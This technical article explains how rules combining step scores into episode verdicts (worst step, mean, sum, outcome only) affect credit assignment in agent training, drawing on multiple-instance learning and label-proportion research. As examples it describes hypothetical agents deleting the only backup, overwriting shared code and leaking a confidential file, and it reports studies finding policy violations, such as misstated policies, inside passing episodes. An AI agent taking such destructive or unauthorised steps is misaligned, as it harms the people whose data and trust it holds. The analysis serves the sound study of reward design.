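# How rules linking step quality to episode verdicts shape what AI agents learn

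## Steps, episodes, verdicts and the rules that join them

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by acting, observing what happened and acting again. Most agents today run on a large language model. Suppose a traveller asks an airline's agent to move a booking. The model looks up the reservation, reads the fare rules, asks the traveller to confirm the new date, changes the record in the airline's database and reports back. Each of these actions is a step, and the full sequence from the request to the end of the task is an episode, also called a trajectory or rollout. When a model solves a mathematics problem in writing, a step is one stage of the reasoning and the episode is the whole solution.

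Agent episodes run from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, and averaged about 64 in one software-engineering set-up it mentions. A turn is one response from the model plus whatever the environment sends back. Paying an expert to grade every turn is expensive, while checking whether a repaired program passes its tests costs almost nothing, so developers often judge the episode once, at the end. That single label or score for the whole episode is its verdict.

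The learner has to work out how much each step contributed to an episode's verdict, a problem known as credit assignment. Verdicts alone don't contain enough information to do this, so the learner has to assume something about how good and bad steps combine. That assumption is an aggregation rule, a function that turns step scores into an episode verdict. Three such rules are common, and they can rank the same episodes very differently.

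### How a verdict changes an agent

An agent chooses its steps by following a policy, which OpenAI's introductory reinforcement learning tutorial, *Part 1*, defines as a rule for deciding what actions to take. A language model's policy gives each possible next step a probability that depends on the situation, and the agent samples a step from these probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities by trial and error. The agent acts and receives numerical rewards, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour with a higher return, which in the simplest case is the sum of the rewards over the episode. If only the finished episode is judged, every reward before the last is zero and the return equals the verdict.

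An algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE shows the mechanism in one line. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives, with the notation slightly changed, the update after one episode is

θ ← θ + η · Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ Gₖ · ∇ log π(aₖ | xₖ)

θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy π, aₖ for the action at step k, and xₖ for the agent's situation at that step. The term ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the parameters to make aₖ more likely in xₖ. Gₖ, the reward from step k onwards, scales that change, while η is a small constant that keeps each change modest and γ discounts delayed rewards. If γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the end, Gₖ equals the verdict at every step, so training multiplies the change for every action by the same number. A positive return makes the actions in the episode more probable. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*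 (2025) explains that a negative return reverses the direction of the change and makes them less probable.

Verdicts of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail are never negative, so many current methods compare episodes with one another. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common choice for language models, runs the same task several times and normalises the verdicts by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If two of four attempts pass, each pass scores +1 and each fail −1. But, as *ProAS* (2026) points out, the same number then updates every step of an episode, whatever the step's merit. In Zhang's example, a single wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Similarly, a reckless step in a passing episode is reinforced as much as the careful steps around it, and more data corrects this only if the recklessness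 makes episodes fail more often.

Developers can also replace the raw verdict with a learned scorer. An outcome reward model learns from verdicts and gives a whole episode one score, which doesn't show which steps raised or lowered it. A process reward model scores each step separately. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write this step score as a number between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the task and the steps so far.

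What counts as a step varies with the application. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists reasoning steps, tool calls and dialogue turns.

### The three rules

Write s₁ to sₙ for the scores of the n steps in an episode, each between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and V for the verdict. The worst-step rule is

V = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

so the verdict equals the lowest score in the episode. When steps are simply good (1) or bad (0), the formula reduces to a strict conjunction: the episode passes if every step is good and fails if any step is bad. Mathematical proof works this way, since one false inference ruins the argument however elegant the rest of it is. Safety checks often do as well. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, audit customer-service agents with tests such as policy compliance, which an episode passes only if the agent's actions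 at every time step satisfy the policy.

The averaging rule is

V = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

and its close relative drops the division and takes the sum, s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ. For episodes of equal length the two give the same ranking. For episodes of different lengths they need not: thirty steps at 0.8 add up to 24, and twenty steps at 0.9 add up to only 18. The sum has a privileged place in the field because the return in reinforcement learning is itself a sum of rewards, so anyone who treats a verdict as a return has already adopted it, perhaps without noticing.

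The outcome-only rule is

V = f(x_end)

where x_end is the final state, meaning the condition in which the agent leaves the world, and f is any function of that state. No step score appears in the formula at all. The benchmark τ², which tests customer-service agents, comes close to it: according to *Willful Disobedience* (2026), its outcome-based evaluation measures whether the final database state and the agent's final communication are correct, and leaves out whether the agent asked for the confirmations it was supposed to ask for.

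The outcome-only rule is easy to confuse with a formula found in papers on process reward models. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combine the step scores of *VersaPRM*, a process reward model for subjects beyond mathematics, by taking the minimum, the average or the last step's score, V = sₙ. The last step's score is still a model's estimate of that step's quality, whereas the outcome-only rule checks the result itself, for instance by running the tests.

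Some researchers multiply the step scores, which is harsher than taking the minimum. A single zero still gives zero, but twenty steps at 0.9 give about 0.12 instead of 0.9. Other rules, such as the softmax pooling discussed in the next section, lie between the minimum and the mean.

### Downward and upward

A rule has two uses, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A rule can also be used in reverse, to infer step scores from verdicts. Under the worst-step rule with good and bad steps, a passing episode shows that every step was good, while a failing one shows that at least one step was bad but not which. Under the averaging rule, a verdict of 0.9 on twenty steps fixes their total at 18 but not how it is distributed, so the learner has to compare many episodes that share some kinds of steps and differ in others. The outcome-only rule gives the learner the least information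 about steps, because step quality is not in the formula. The usual solution is to restart the task many times from each intermediate point and record how often it succeeds. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this measures the chance of success after a step, not whether the step itself was correct.

The rule can turn step scores into one number for the episode. Zeng and colleagues use that number to pick the best of several candidate solutions, but it can also serve as the reward in training. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023), an early example of the training use, a language model learned from step scores combined by taking their average, product, maximum or minimum.

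In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), Early, Bewley and colleagues trained a neural network on complete episodes from simulated tasks, such as collecting a key and then steering to a treasure, with one total score per episode. The network output a reward for every step, and training minimised the squared difference between the sum of those rewards and the episode's score. This used the sum downward, to infer step rewards from episode scores. The researchers then trained a new agent on the inferred rewards, and it performed as well as, and sometimes better than, agents with access to the true rewards. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had generated the episode scores by adding up step rewards, so the rule that the network assumed was correct by construction. Scores from human judges might not follow that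 rule.

A developer can use a different rule in each direction, for example by inferring step scores on the assumption that verdicts are averages and then rewarding the agent by its worst step. The choice of rule also doesn't always follow test results. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares the product, minimum, maximum and mean for choosing among mathematics solutions. The maximum did badly and the mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the paper made the minimum its default on the grounds that a single error invalidates a proof.

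### A warning about the word "positive"

Much of the theory behind the downward use comes from multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which labels belong to groups of items ("bags") but the goal is to learn about single items ("instances"). For agents, the bag is the episode and the instances are its steps. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) gives the field's standard assumption that a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive instance and negative otherwise. If positive is 1 and negative is 0, the bag's label is the maximum of its instances' labels.

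A maximum sounds like the opposite of the worst-step rule. It is the same rule with the scale turned over, because researchers who apply this theory to errors give the label "positive" to the bad step. Jia and colleagues write 1 for a piece of reasoning that contains an error and 0 for one without. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, a collection of 596 agent episodes averaging 24 steps, do likewise with danger: 1 marks an unsafe episode, and a safe episode has no risky steps. Let eᵢ = 1 − sᵢ be the badness of step i. Then

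max(e₁, …, eₙ) = 1 − min(s₁, …, sₙ)

and the highest badness picks out exactly the step with the lowest quality. Averages survive the flip unchanged in form, since mean badness is one minus mean quality. Mandlík (2020), in *Mapping the Internet*, a thesis on learning from grouped data, pairs the standard assumption with the maximum and the mean with what the field calls the collective assumption, under which the bag's label depends on many instances together. Carbonneau and colleagues give a traffic jam as an example: one car in a photograph does not make a jam.

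Some papers take a maximum over step quality without flipping the scale, which is easy to misread. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* does this in one variant, to explore the idea that a single decisively good step might be enough for a correct answer. Under that rule, an episode scores low only if none of its steps scores high. Before comparing two papers, it helps to check whether 1 means good or bad in each.

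### Three episodes

Suppose three agents each take twenty steps on the same maintenance job. Agent A works carefully on nineteen steps, scoring 0.9 on each, but deletes the only backup on the other, which scores 0. The job's final test does not check backups, so the task still passes. Agent B does mediocre work, scoring 0.8 on every step, and passes. Agent C works carefully on all twenty steps, scoring 0.9 on each, but the task fails, perhaps because an outside server went down.

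| Episode | Step scores | Task | Minimum | Mean | Sum | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nineteen at 0.9, one at 0 | passes | 0 | 0.855 | 17.1 | 1 |
| B | twenty at 0.8 | passes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 16.0 | 1 |
| C | twenty at 0.9 | fails | 0.90 | 0.90 | 18.0 | 0 |

By the mean, C ranks first, A second and B last. Deleting the backup lowered A's mean by only 0.045, less than half of what B lost by being slightly worse at everything. This depends on the length of the episode. With nine steps A and B would tie at 0.80, and in any longer episode A would rank above B despite having destroyed the backup. The outcome-only rule ties A with B and puts both above C, the one agent that did nothing wrong. The minimum ranks them C, B, A, and is the only one of the three rules that puts the destructive episode last. A policy trained on these numbers learns whichever ordering the developer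 picked.

Episodes often pass despite containing a violation. Cao and colleagues tested three language models on τ-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark described above, and found that between 27 and 78 per cent of the reported successes contained one. A language model did the judging, and the violations include misstating a policy to a customer, so many may be far less serious than deleting a backup. The violations in *Willful Disobedience* are often milder still. In Claude episodes with a perfect τ² reward, 449 of the 723 violations consisted of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbids.

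Those 449 instances show a weakness of the minimum that the example doesn't show. If a breach of message etiquette scores 0, as the loss of the backup does, the minimum is 0 for both episodes and can't distinguish between them. Wang and colleagues avoid this in HINTBench by excluding ordinary functional bugs and marking only failures that could have irreversible or high-stakes consequences. The worst-step rule needs a similar limit on which steps can score 0.

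The effect of a rule also depends on what the step scores measure. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) separates scores for whether a step is correct from scores for how likely the task is to succeed from that point on. The minimum and the product suit correctness scores. For likelihood-of-success scores, using the last one worked significantly better, because each one already estimates the final outcome. If episode A is given likelihood-of-success scores, the step that deletes the backup may well receive 0.9 like all the others, because deleting the backup does not make the final test harder to pass. The minimum for episode A is then 0.9, and the worst-step rule ranks A above B.

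## One bad step fails the episode: finding the step from failed verdicts

The worst-step rule came into machine learning through chemistry. A drug molecule works by fitting into a pocket on a much larger protein. The molecule can take many shapes because some of its bonds rotate. A laboratory can measure whether a molecule binds, but not which of its shapes binds. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, compared this to a locksmith who wants to know what sort of key opens a supply room. The staff won't say which key is right and hand over their whole key chains, so the locksmith knows only that each chain has a working key.

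Their formal version of the puzzle became the standard multiple-instance assumption. For an agent, the episode corresponds to the molecule, and a bad step to a shape that binds.

Dietterich and colleagues tried the idea on two collections, of 92 and 102 molecules, that people had classed by smell as musky or not. They described each shape by 166 measurements and searched for a box, a permitted range for each measurement. Their best algorithm started from one shape and expanded the box to try to include at least one shape of every musky molecule and no shape of any other. It predicted 89 per cent of the molecules correctly. Algorithms did very poorly when they treated every shape of a musky molecule as musky, which is like treating every step of a failed episode as bad.

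### What passes and failures are worth

A pass means every step was good, just as an inactive molecule has no shape that binds to the target. A failure shows only that at least one step was bad, which for a twenty-step episode leaves 1,048,575 possible patterns of good and bad steps.

A failed verdict is weaker evidence against any one step when the episode is longer. Suppose each step independently has a 2 per cent chance of being bad, and one bad step fails the episode. About 33 per cent of 20-step episodes then fail, and a step picked at random from a failed one has a 6 per cent chance of being bad. With 100 steps, 87 per cent of episodes fail, and the chance for a step from a failed one is 2.3 per cent, barely above the original 2 per cent.

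The learner narrows down which step was bad by comparing episodes. Suppose a coding agent reads a configuration file, edits a test, overwrites the shared copy of the code and writes a summary, and the episode fails. In another episode it does the same things without the overwriting, and passes. Because one bad step would have failed the second episode, its three steps must be good, which leaves the overwriting as the bad step. This kind of comparison works well only if steps recur, and two steps written by a language model are rarely identical. In practice the learner is a neural network that scores a step from its content, so a pass also counts in favour of similar steps in other episodes.

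### How many verdicts the learner needs

If steps were independent draws, finding the bad ones from episode verdicts would reduce to learning with one-sided label noise, as Blum and Kalai (1998) showed in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*. The learner picks one step at random from each episode and labels it with the episode's verdict. A bad step always gets the label "bad", because its episode failed. A good step gets the right label only if every other step in the episode was good. With 2 per cent bad steps and 20 steps per episode, about 32 per cent of good steps get the wrong label. Only good steps are mislabelled, so any efficient algorithm that tolerates this one-sided noise can be used to learn efficiently from episode verdicts.

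An agent's steps are not independent, since each one responds to earlier ones. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, allowed any dependence among the items in a group and still proved that the number of labelled groups a learner needs grows only logarithmically with group size. Lengthening an episode from 20 steps to 100 multiplies the logarithm by about 1.5. The result covers any rule that turns good-or-bad labels on items into a pass or fail for the group, provided the learner knows the rule in advance.

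The proof is a counting argument. Each candidate rule for judging steps determines a verdict for every episode, so two candidates that agree on every step in the data also agree on every verdict. The candidates can therefore label the episodes in no more ways than they can label the steps. There are mr steps in m episodes of r steps each. If the candidates have a finite VC dimension d, a measure of their flexibility, the number of ways they can label those steps grows only like (mr)ᵈ. To fit every possible set of verdicts on m episodes, they would need to label the episodes in 2ᵐ ways. Once m is much larger than d · log(mr), they can't do this, and a candidate that fits the data probably predicts new verdicts well too.

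### Good at episodes, bad at steps

That guarantee covers predictions of verdicts, and Sabato and Tishby give a short counterexample showing that it doesn't extend to steps. Suppose every group contains both a positive and a negative item. Then every group is positive, and the labels contain no information about which item is which. Similarly, an agent that takes one careful step and one reckless step in every episode would fail every time. A learner that always predicts failure would always be right, even if it mistook the careful step for the reckless one, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake.

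Doran and Ray (2016), in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions*, worked out what has to be true for a learner to do better. In their example, every photograph of a spoon also shows a fork, and no fork appears without a spoon, so nobody could learn from labels on whole pictures which of the two is the spoon. A single picture of a fork alone, labelled "no spoon", would be enough to tell them apart. Their condition is that whenever a good item appears, its group passes with probability at least γ, for some γ above zero. Bad items then always come from failing groups, and good items do so at most a fraction 1 − γ of the time, so a learner can separate them by how often their groups fail. Doran and Ray therefore predicted that ordinary methods, trained as if each item had its group's label, would rank items well, and experiments on 55 data sets supported this prediction.

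The number of examples in the theorem grows roughly as 1/γ. If steps are independent, γ is the chance that a good step comes from a passing episode, which equals q^(r−1), where q is the share of good steps and r is the length of the episode. If 10 per cent of steps are bad, this chance is about 14 per cent for 20-step episodes and about 1 in 34,000 for 100-step episodes. The data needed to judge steps can therefore grow exponentially with episode length, while the data needed to predict verdicts grows with its logarithm.

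An agent's habits can make the bad step hard to identify, even in short episodes. If an agent writes a log entry whenever it is about to delete a directory, and at no other time, developers can't tell from the verdicts alone which of the two steps caused a failure. They can test this by rerunning the task with the log entry but without the deletion.

A neural network can learn to classify groups without learning to classify their items, even when the data would allow it to learn both. Such networks usually end in a pooling function, which combines their computations about the items into one prediction for the group. In attention pooling, the network gives each item a weight, uses the weights to combine the items' internal representations, and classifies the result. Jang and Kwon, in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, tested several versions on groups of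 handwritten digits, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. One attention method scored 0.84 on groups and 0.32 on single digits, and another scored 0.85 and 0.22. Conjunctive pooling, which classifies each item separately and then weights the results, scored 0.79 and 0.64. Jang and Kwon argue that, of the five kinds of pooling they analyse, only conjunctive pooling can learn items that depend on one another. Sabato and Tishby's counterexample still holds for any pooling function.

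Jang and Kwon's theory also rules out scorers that use information from outside an item to judge it. A language model that judges step 12 after reading steps 1 to 11 seems to be such a scorer.

### Training a step scorer on right and wrong answers

Jia and colleagues avoid this difficulty by changing the items to prefixes, each consisting of a mathematics question and all the solution steps up to some point. They do this because later steps build on any earlier error, so it is no longer clear whether a later step is correct in itself. A prefix is labelled 1 (bad) if it contains an error anywhere, and 0 otherwise. The labels of successive prefixes can therefore only switch from 0 to 1, as in 0, 0, 1, 1, and the switch marks the first error. The scorer is a language model with a small classifier on top, which gives each prefix a probability of being bad. The model's input is only the prefix,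 so the score uses no information from outside the item.

This choice lets a learner predict every verdict from the last prefix, which is the whole solution, and ignore the others. This happened when Jia and colleagues used the maximum as their pooling function, which is the literal form of the rule. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Math-Shepherd, a set of about 445,000 written solutions, using only whether the final answer was right. On wrong solutions, the average predicted probability of error stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply. Early in training, the model got better at locating errors, but that ability then collapsed and the model became an outcome reward model.

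Their remedy is a softened maximum, which they call softmax-weighted-sum pooling:

p̂ = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Here pₜ is the predicted probability that prefix t is bad, and p̂ is the prediction for the whole solution. Prefixes with higher pₜ get more weight, and a lower temperature α strengthens this effect. The prediction p̂ approaches the maximum pₜ as α approaches zero and the mean pₜ as α grows.

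Take a failed solution of four steps whose first error is in step 3. Training pushes p̂ towards 1.

| Predictions for the four prefixes | Maximum | α = 0.2 | α = 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last flagged: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Correct: 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| All flagged: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the maximum, the lazy answer in the top row already gets a perfect score, so the learner has no reason to improve on it. At α = 1, that answer scores 0.48, and the learner can raise its score by flagging earlier prefixes. But flagging every prefix scores 1, while the correct answer scores only 0.73. Only passing solutions penalize excessive flagging, because any flag on them counts as a mistake.

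Jia and colleagues prove that for a small enough α the true labels are the unique best solution, except on items that occur with probability zero. The proof assumes that a fixed number M exists such that, for any set of good items, the probability of meeting one in a failing group is at most M times the probability in a passing group. This is close to Doran and Ray's condition, with 1/(M + 1) as γ. Jia and colleagues call the assumption mild, which is debatable for hard tasks. If a model never solves a problem, its correct opening steps on that problem occur only in failures, so no M is large enough.

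The theorem also doesn't cover the main experiments, which used α = 1. Its proof assumes that α is below 0.5 whatever the length of the solutions, and below about 0.2 if they can have 20 steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best solution, either. Jia and colleagues hold the weights wₜ fixed while computing each update. Otherwise, the update pushes hardest on prefixes that already look bad and may push the others the wrong way, so an early wrong guess can reinforce itself. In one comparison, fixing the weights raised the average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

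The trained scorer can locate an error precisely. In one solution that counts the ways to seat 14 debaters, it gave the first two prefixes error probabilities of 0.14 and 0.07. The third step gives 6 × 518,400 as 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400, and the probability rose to 0.99.

That solution comes from ProcessBench, a benchmark of about 3,400 mathematics solutions in which people marked the first error, if there was one. A scorer's F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of faulty solutions in which it identifies the first error with the share of correct solutions in which it flags no errors. The table compares the 7-billion-parameter version with two other methods on the benchmark's four parts. PQM trains a scorer to rank steps and needs an estimate of where the first error lies. ImplicitPRM learns from verdicts through a sum over steps.

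| Method | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted pooling | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| ImplicitPRM | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |

The softmax scorer's lead comes entirely from the easier problems. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in only 11 per cent of faulty solutions. With a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, its lead was larger, at 37.6 against 30.9 for ImplicitPRM. In that comparison, it scored lower than ImplicitPRM on GSM8K but higher on the three harder parts.

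Temperature explains some of this unevenness. Raising the temperature α lowered the score on GSM8K and raised it on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A higher temperature makes more prefixes suspect, which helps where errors are plentiful and hurts where most prefixes are fine. Jia and colleagues chose α = 1 by trying values on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which has step labels. Verdicts alone don't show which temperature locates errors best, so a developer without step labels would have to guess.

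Jia and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had marked the first error. They labelled 30,000 of the solutions by whether each contained any error, then discarded the marks, so the worst-step rule held by construction. With a 4-billion-parameter model and α = 0.2, softmax-weighted pooling reached an average F1 of 64.3 on ProcessBench. It scored higher than averaging, attention pooling and conjunctive pooling (the method that Jang and Kwon's theory favours), and nearly as high as a scorer trained on the step labels.

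The jump from 40.2 to 64.3 could have several causes, since the model, the data and the temperature all changed. Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning break the rule and may account for some of the difference, but probably only a little. When Jia and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the correct PRM800K solutions with faulty ones still labelled "correct", the score fell only to 62.0.

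The method also worked outside mathematics. On questions from 14 fields, including law and physics, it scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for a scorer trained on step labels. However, both flagged errors in about two-thirds of the error-free solutions. The best temperature on these questions was 0.03.

Of the limits Jia and colleagues state, solution length is the most serious for agents. Their solutions typically had fewer than a few dozen steps, and they don't know whether the method would work with hundreds or thousands. They also train only on solutions in which no later step repairs an earlier mistake.

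### Between the worst step and the mean

The temperature works as a dial between the worst-step rule and the averaging rule. Sabato and Tishby analyse another, based on what mathematicians call a p-norm. For badness scores e₁ to eₙ between 0 and 1, and with their scale adjusted to match, the badness of the episode is

((e₁ᵖ + e₂ᵖ + … + eₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1, the formula gives the mean of the step scores. If every step is either good or bad, the mean is the share of bad steps, and the problem is known as learning from label proportions. As p grows, the result approaches the maximum step score. For every p from 1 up, the result changes by no more than the largest change in any single step score, which is the condition Sabato and Tishby's theorems for graded scores require. Their guarantees for predicting verdicts therefore hold for all these values of p.

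Here is what each setting makes of an episode with one completely bad step and no other flaw.

| Setting | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (p = 1) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| p = 2 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| p = 10 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Softmax, α = 1 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Softmax, α = 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Softmax, α = 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |

With a fixed parameter value, both versions behave more like the mean as episodes get longer. The softmax version gives this episode a badness of at least 0.5 only if α is at most 1/ln(n − 1), which is 0.34 for 20 steps and 0.22 for 100. A temperature that suits short mathematics solutions may be too high for an agent that takes a hundred turns.

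The softmax version can make an episode look better when one of its steps gets worse, which matters if anyone uses it to score episodes. With α = 0.2, an episode of two steps with badness 1 and 0 gets a badness score of 0.993. If the flawless step's badness rises to 0.5, the score falls to 0.962, because that step takes weight away from the worse one. The p-norm score never falls when a step gets worse.

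Results on medical images suggest that the rule that produced the verdicts may not be the best one for a learner to pool by. Rymarczyk, Borowa and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Self-Attention for Weakly-supervised Image Classification using Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, compared pooling functions on breast-tissue images, which count as malignant if they contain at least one cancer cell. The worst-step rule holds there by definition, yet averaging the scores of small patches gave 67.2 per cent accuracy and taking the maximum gave 61.4. On colon images, whose labels follow the same kind of rule, the maximum did better, with 84.2 per cent against 77.2 for averaging. There were only 58 breast images, so that result is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the collapse that Jia and colleagues saw with the maximum.

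Some verdicts follow a threshold. Rymarczyk and colleagues describe a score for gut biopsies that depends on whether white blood cells have invaded more than half of the tissue's small glands. A company might tolerate two clumsy replies from a customer-service agent but fail the episode at the third. A pass then shows only that fewer than three replies were clumsy, so the learner can no longer conclude from it that every step was good.

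Other failures come from a combination of steps. Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, give the example of sorting photographs into beaches, deserts and oceans. A photograph with only sand could be a desert and one with only water could be an ocean, so identifying a beach requires both. Similarly, an agent might read a confidential file and later post a message containing its contents to a public forum. Reading the file may have been part of the job and posting messages may be routine, so a scorer that looks at each step in isolation will struggle to find the bad one. If the items being scored are prefixes of the episode instead of single steps, the worst-step rule fits again, because the first prefix that contains both actions is bad even if neither action would be bad alone.

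## The verdict as an average or total of step quality

Some judgements depend on how much of something there is. A two-day electrocardiogram contains thousands of heartbeats, and a few odd ones need not mean much. In *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification*, Shanmugam, Blalock and Guttag (2018) labelled each patient only by whether they died of heart disease within a set number of days. They assumed that high-risk patients have a larger share of worrying beats, which is the collective assumption from the first section in its simplest form.

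Their network scored short runs of beats and averaged the highest 20 per cent of the scores. It predicted deaths within 90 days with an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging the top 10 or 50 per cent worked about as well. A version that learned the aggregation rule reached only 0.64. Of the roughly 5,000 patients, 107 died in that period, which may be too few for a network to learn both the scores and the rule for combining them.

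### What a proportion leaves open

An election leaves a political analyst with a problem in learning from label proportions. The analyst knows a good deal about the voters in each district and how the district voted, but not how anyone in it voted. In symbols, the learner sees k items and the proportion

α = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₖ) / k

where yᵢ is 1 for a good item and 0 for a bad one, but it never sees the individual labels. For an agent, the items are steps and α is the verdict.

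An average verdict of 0.9 on twenty steps means that exactly two were bad, which leaves 190 possible pairs. This narrows the possibilities far more than a failure under the worst-step rule, which leaves 1,048,575 patterns, but it still doesn't identify the bad steps.

The obvious method, proportion matching, trains a scorer until its average score over each group equals the observed proportion. Suppose an agent makes one database query and one edit in every episode, and every verdict is 0.5. A scorer that rates queries good and edits bad fits perfectly, but so does one that rates them the other way round, or one that gives every step 0.5. Only the first would also fit an episode with two queries, one edit and a verdict of 0.67. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Choi and colleagues, 2023) warns that without such variety, a good predictor of proportions can be a very bad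 predictor of individual labels.

*Rethinking Learning from Label Proportions via Moment Matching* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracts more information from the same proportions by also matching pairs, triples and larger sets of labels. In the example, the query and the edit are never both good. The scorer that gives each 0.5 predicts that both will be good a quarter of the time, so pair matching rules it out. Pair matching doesn't rule out the reversed scorer, because it too predicts one good step per episode.

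### A loss that is right on average

Busa-Fekete and colleagues took a different route, which they call EasyLLP. Training normally minimises a loss ℓ(x, y), the penalty for the scorer's prediction on step x when the true label is y. Without the true label, the learner could give each step a random one, "good" with probability α. That label is mostly background. The step itself supplied only one of the k labels behind α, and the other k − 1 are good at the overall rate p, whatever this step is like. Subtracting the background, scaling up what is left and averaging over the random draw gives

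ℓ̃(x, α) = [p + k(α − p)] · ℓ(x, good) + [1 − p − k(α − p)] · ℓ(x, bad)

If episodes have twenty steps and 90 per cent of all steps are good (k = 20, p = 0.9), every step in an episode gets the same two weights.

| Verdict α | Weight on "good" | Weight on "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

In the last row, the loss treats all twenty steps as bad, although seventeen were good. These errors average out over many episodes. A good step appears in episodes whose verdicts average 0.905, and at that value the weights are exactly 1 and 0. For a bad step, the average is 0.855 and the weights are 0 and 1.

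The drawback is noise. In any one 20-step episode, the other nineteen steps move the weights up or down with a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is more than the difference of 1 between a good step and a bad one. With 100 steps, the standard deviation is 3.0. The variance rises from 1.7 to 8.9, roughly in proportion to episode length, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that it grows linearly in general. If the random labels had been kept, the variance would have grown with the square of the group size.

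Applebaum, Dick and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions*, removed even the linear growth. When a verdict is a little high by chance, EasyLLP pushes all k steps towards "good" at once, and the pushes add up. Their loss subtracts the push that a typical group would receive, which holds the variance below a limit that doesn't depend on k. They show that the remaining error shrinks with the number of groups much as it would with the same number of individually labelled items, so a verdict on a long episode is about as informative as one step label.

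In the worst case, a group's average label can't be worth much more than a single item's label. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, 2025) constructs a problem with only two candidate scorers in which no algorithm can reliably pick the right one unless the total number of items grows in proportion to the group size.

All of these guarantees assume that items are grouped at random, but an agent's steps share an episode because one led to another. Ma and colleagues tested the methods on photographs of ten kinds of object, in groups of 16. With random groups, proportion matching classified 94 per cent of single photographs correctly, against 33 per cent for EasyLLP and 45 per cent for the method of Applebaum and colleagues. When similar photographs shared a group, proportion matching stayed at 93 per cent, but the other two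 fell to 11 per cent, barely better than guessing.

Ma and colleagues blame the negative weights. A flexible network can drive the loss far below zero by becoming confidently wrong wherever a weight is negative, even though the loss is right on average for any fixed scorer. Both methods did poorly even with random groups, so grouping similar photographs only made an existing weakness worse. With larger groups of 64 photographs, though, grouping similar ones raised the accuracy of proportion matching from 75 to 86 per cent. Large random groups all have nearly the same proportions, while groups of similar photographs differ more, which probably gives the learner more to compare.

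Matching larger sets of labels did better still, with 84 and 89 per cent for those two cases. On blood cells, which Ma and colleagues grouped mostly by patient, it raised the F1 score, averaged over 13 cell types, from 29 for proportion matching to 70. Both figures are optimistic because they chose the checkpoint with the best test score in each training run. The method also assumes that once the scorer has seen the items, knowing one item's label would not help predict another's. That is doubtful for an agent whose mistakes lead to further mistakes.

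### Recovering step rewards from totals

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the problem, in which the verdict is a sum. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, consider an agent that sees every step it takes but receives only the total reward at the end. Suppose a coding agent's episodes contain these steps:

| Reads | Edits | Deletions | Total |
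|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The first two rows fix a read at 0.9 and an edit at 0.5, and the third then gives the deletion 0. With noisy totals and many episodes, no set of rewards fits exactly, so the learner takes the one with the smallest squared errors:

r̂ = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹ DᵀV

Each row of D counts how often each kind of step occurred in one episode, and V lists the totals. λ is a small constant that keeps the answer finite when the counts don't determine it.

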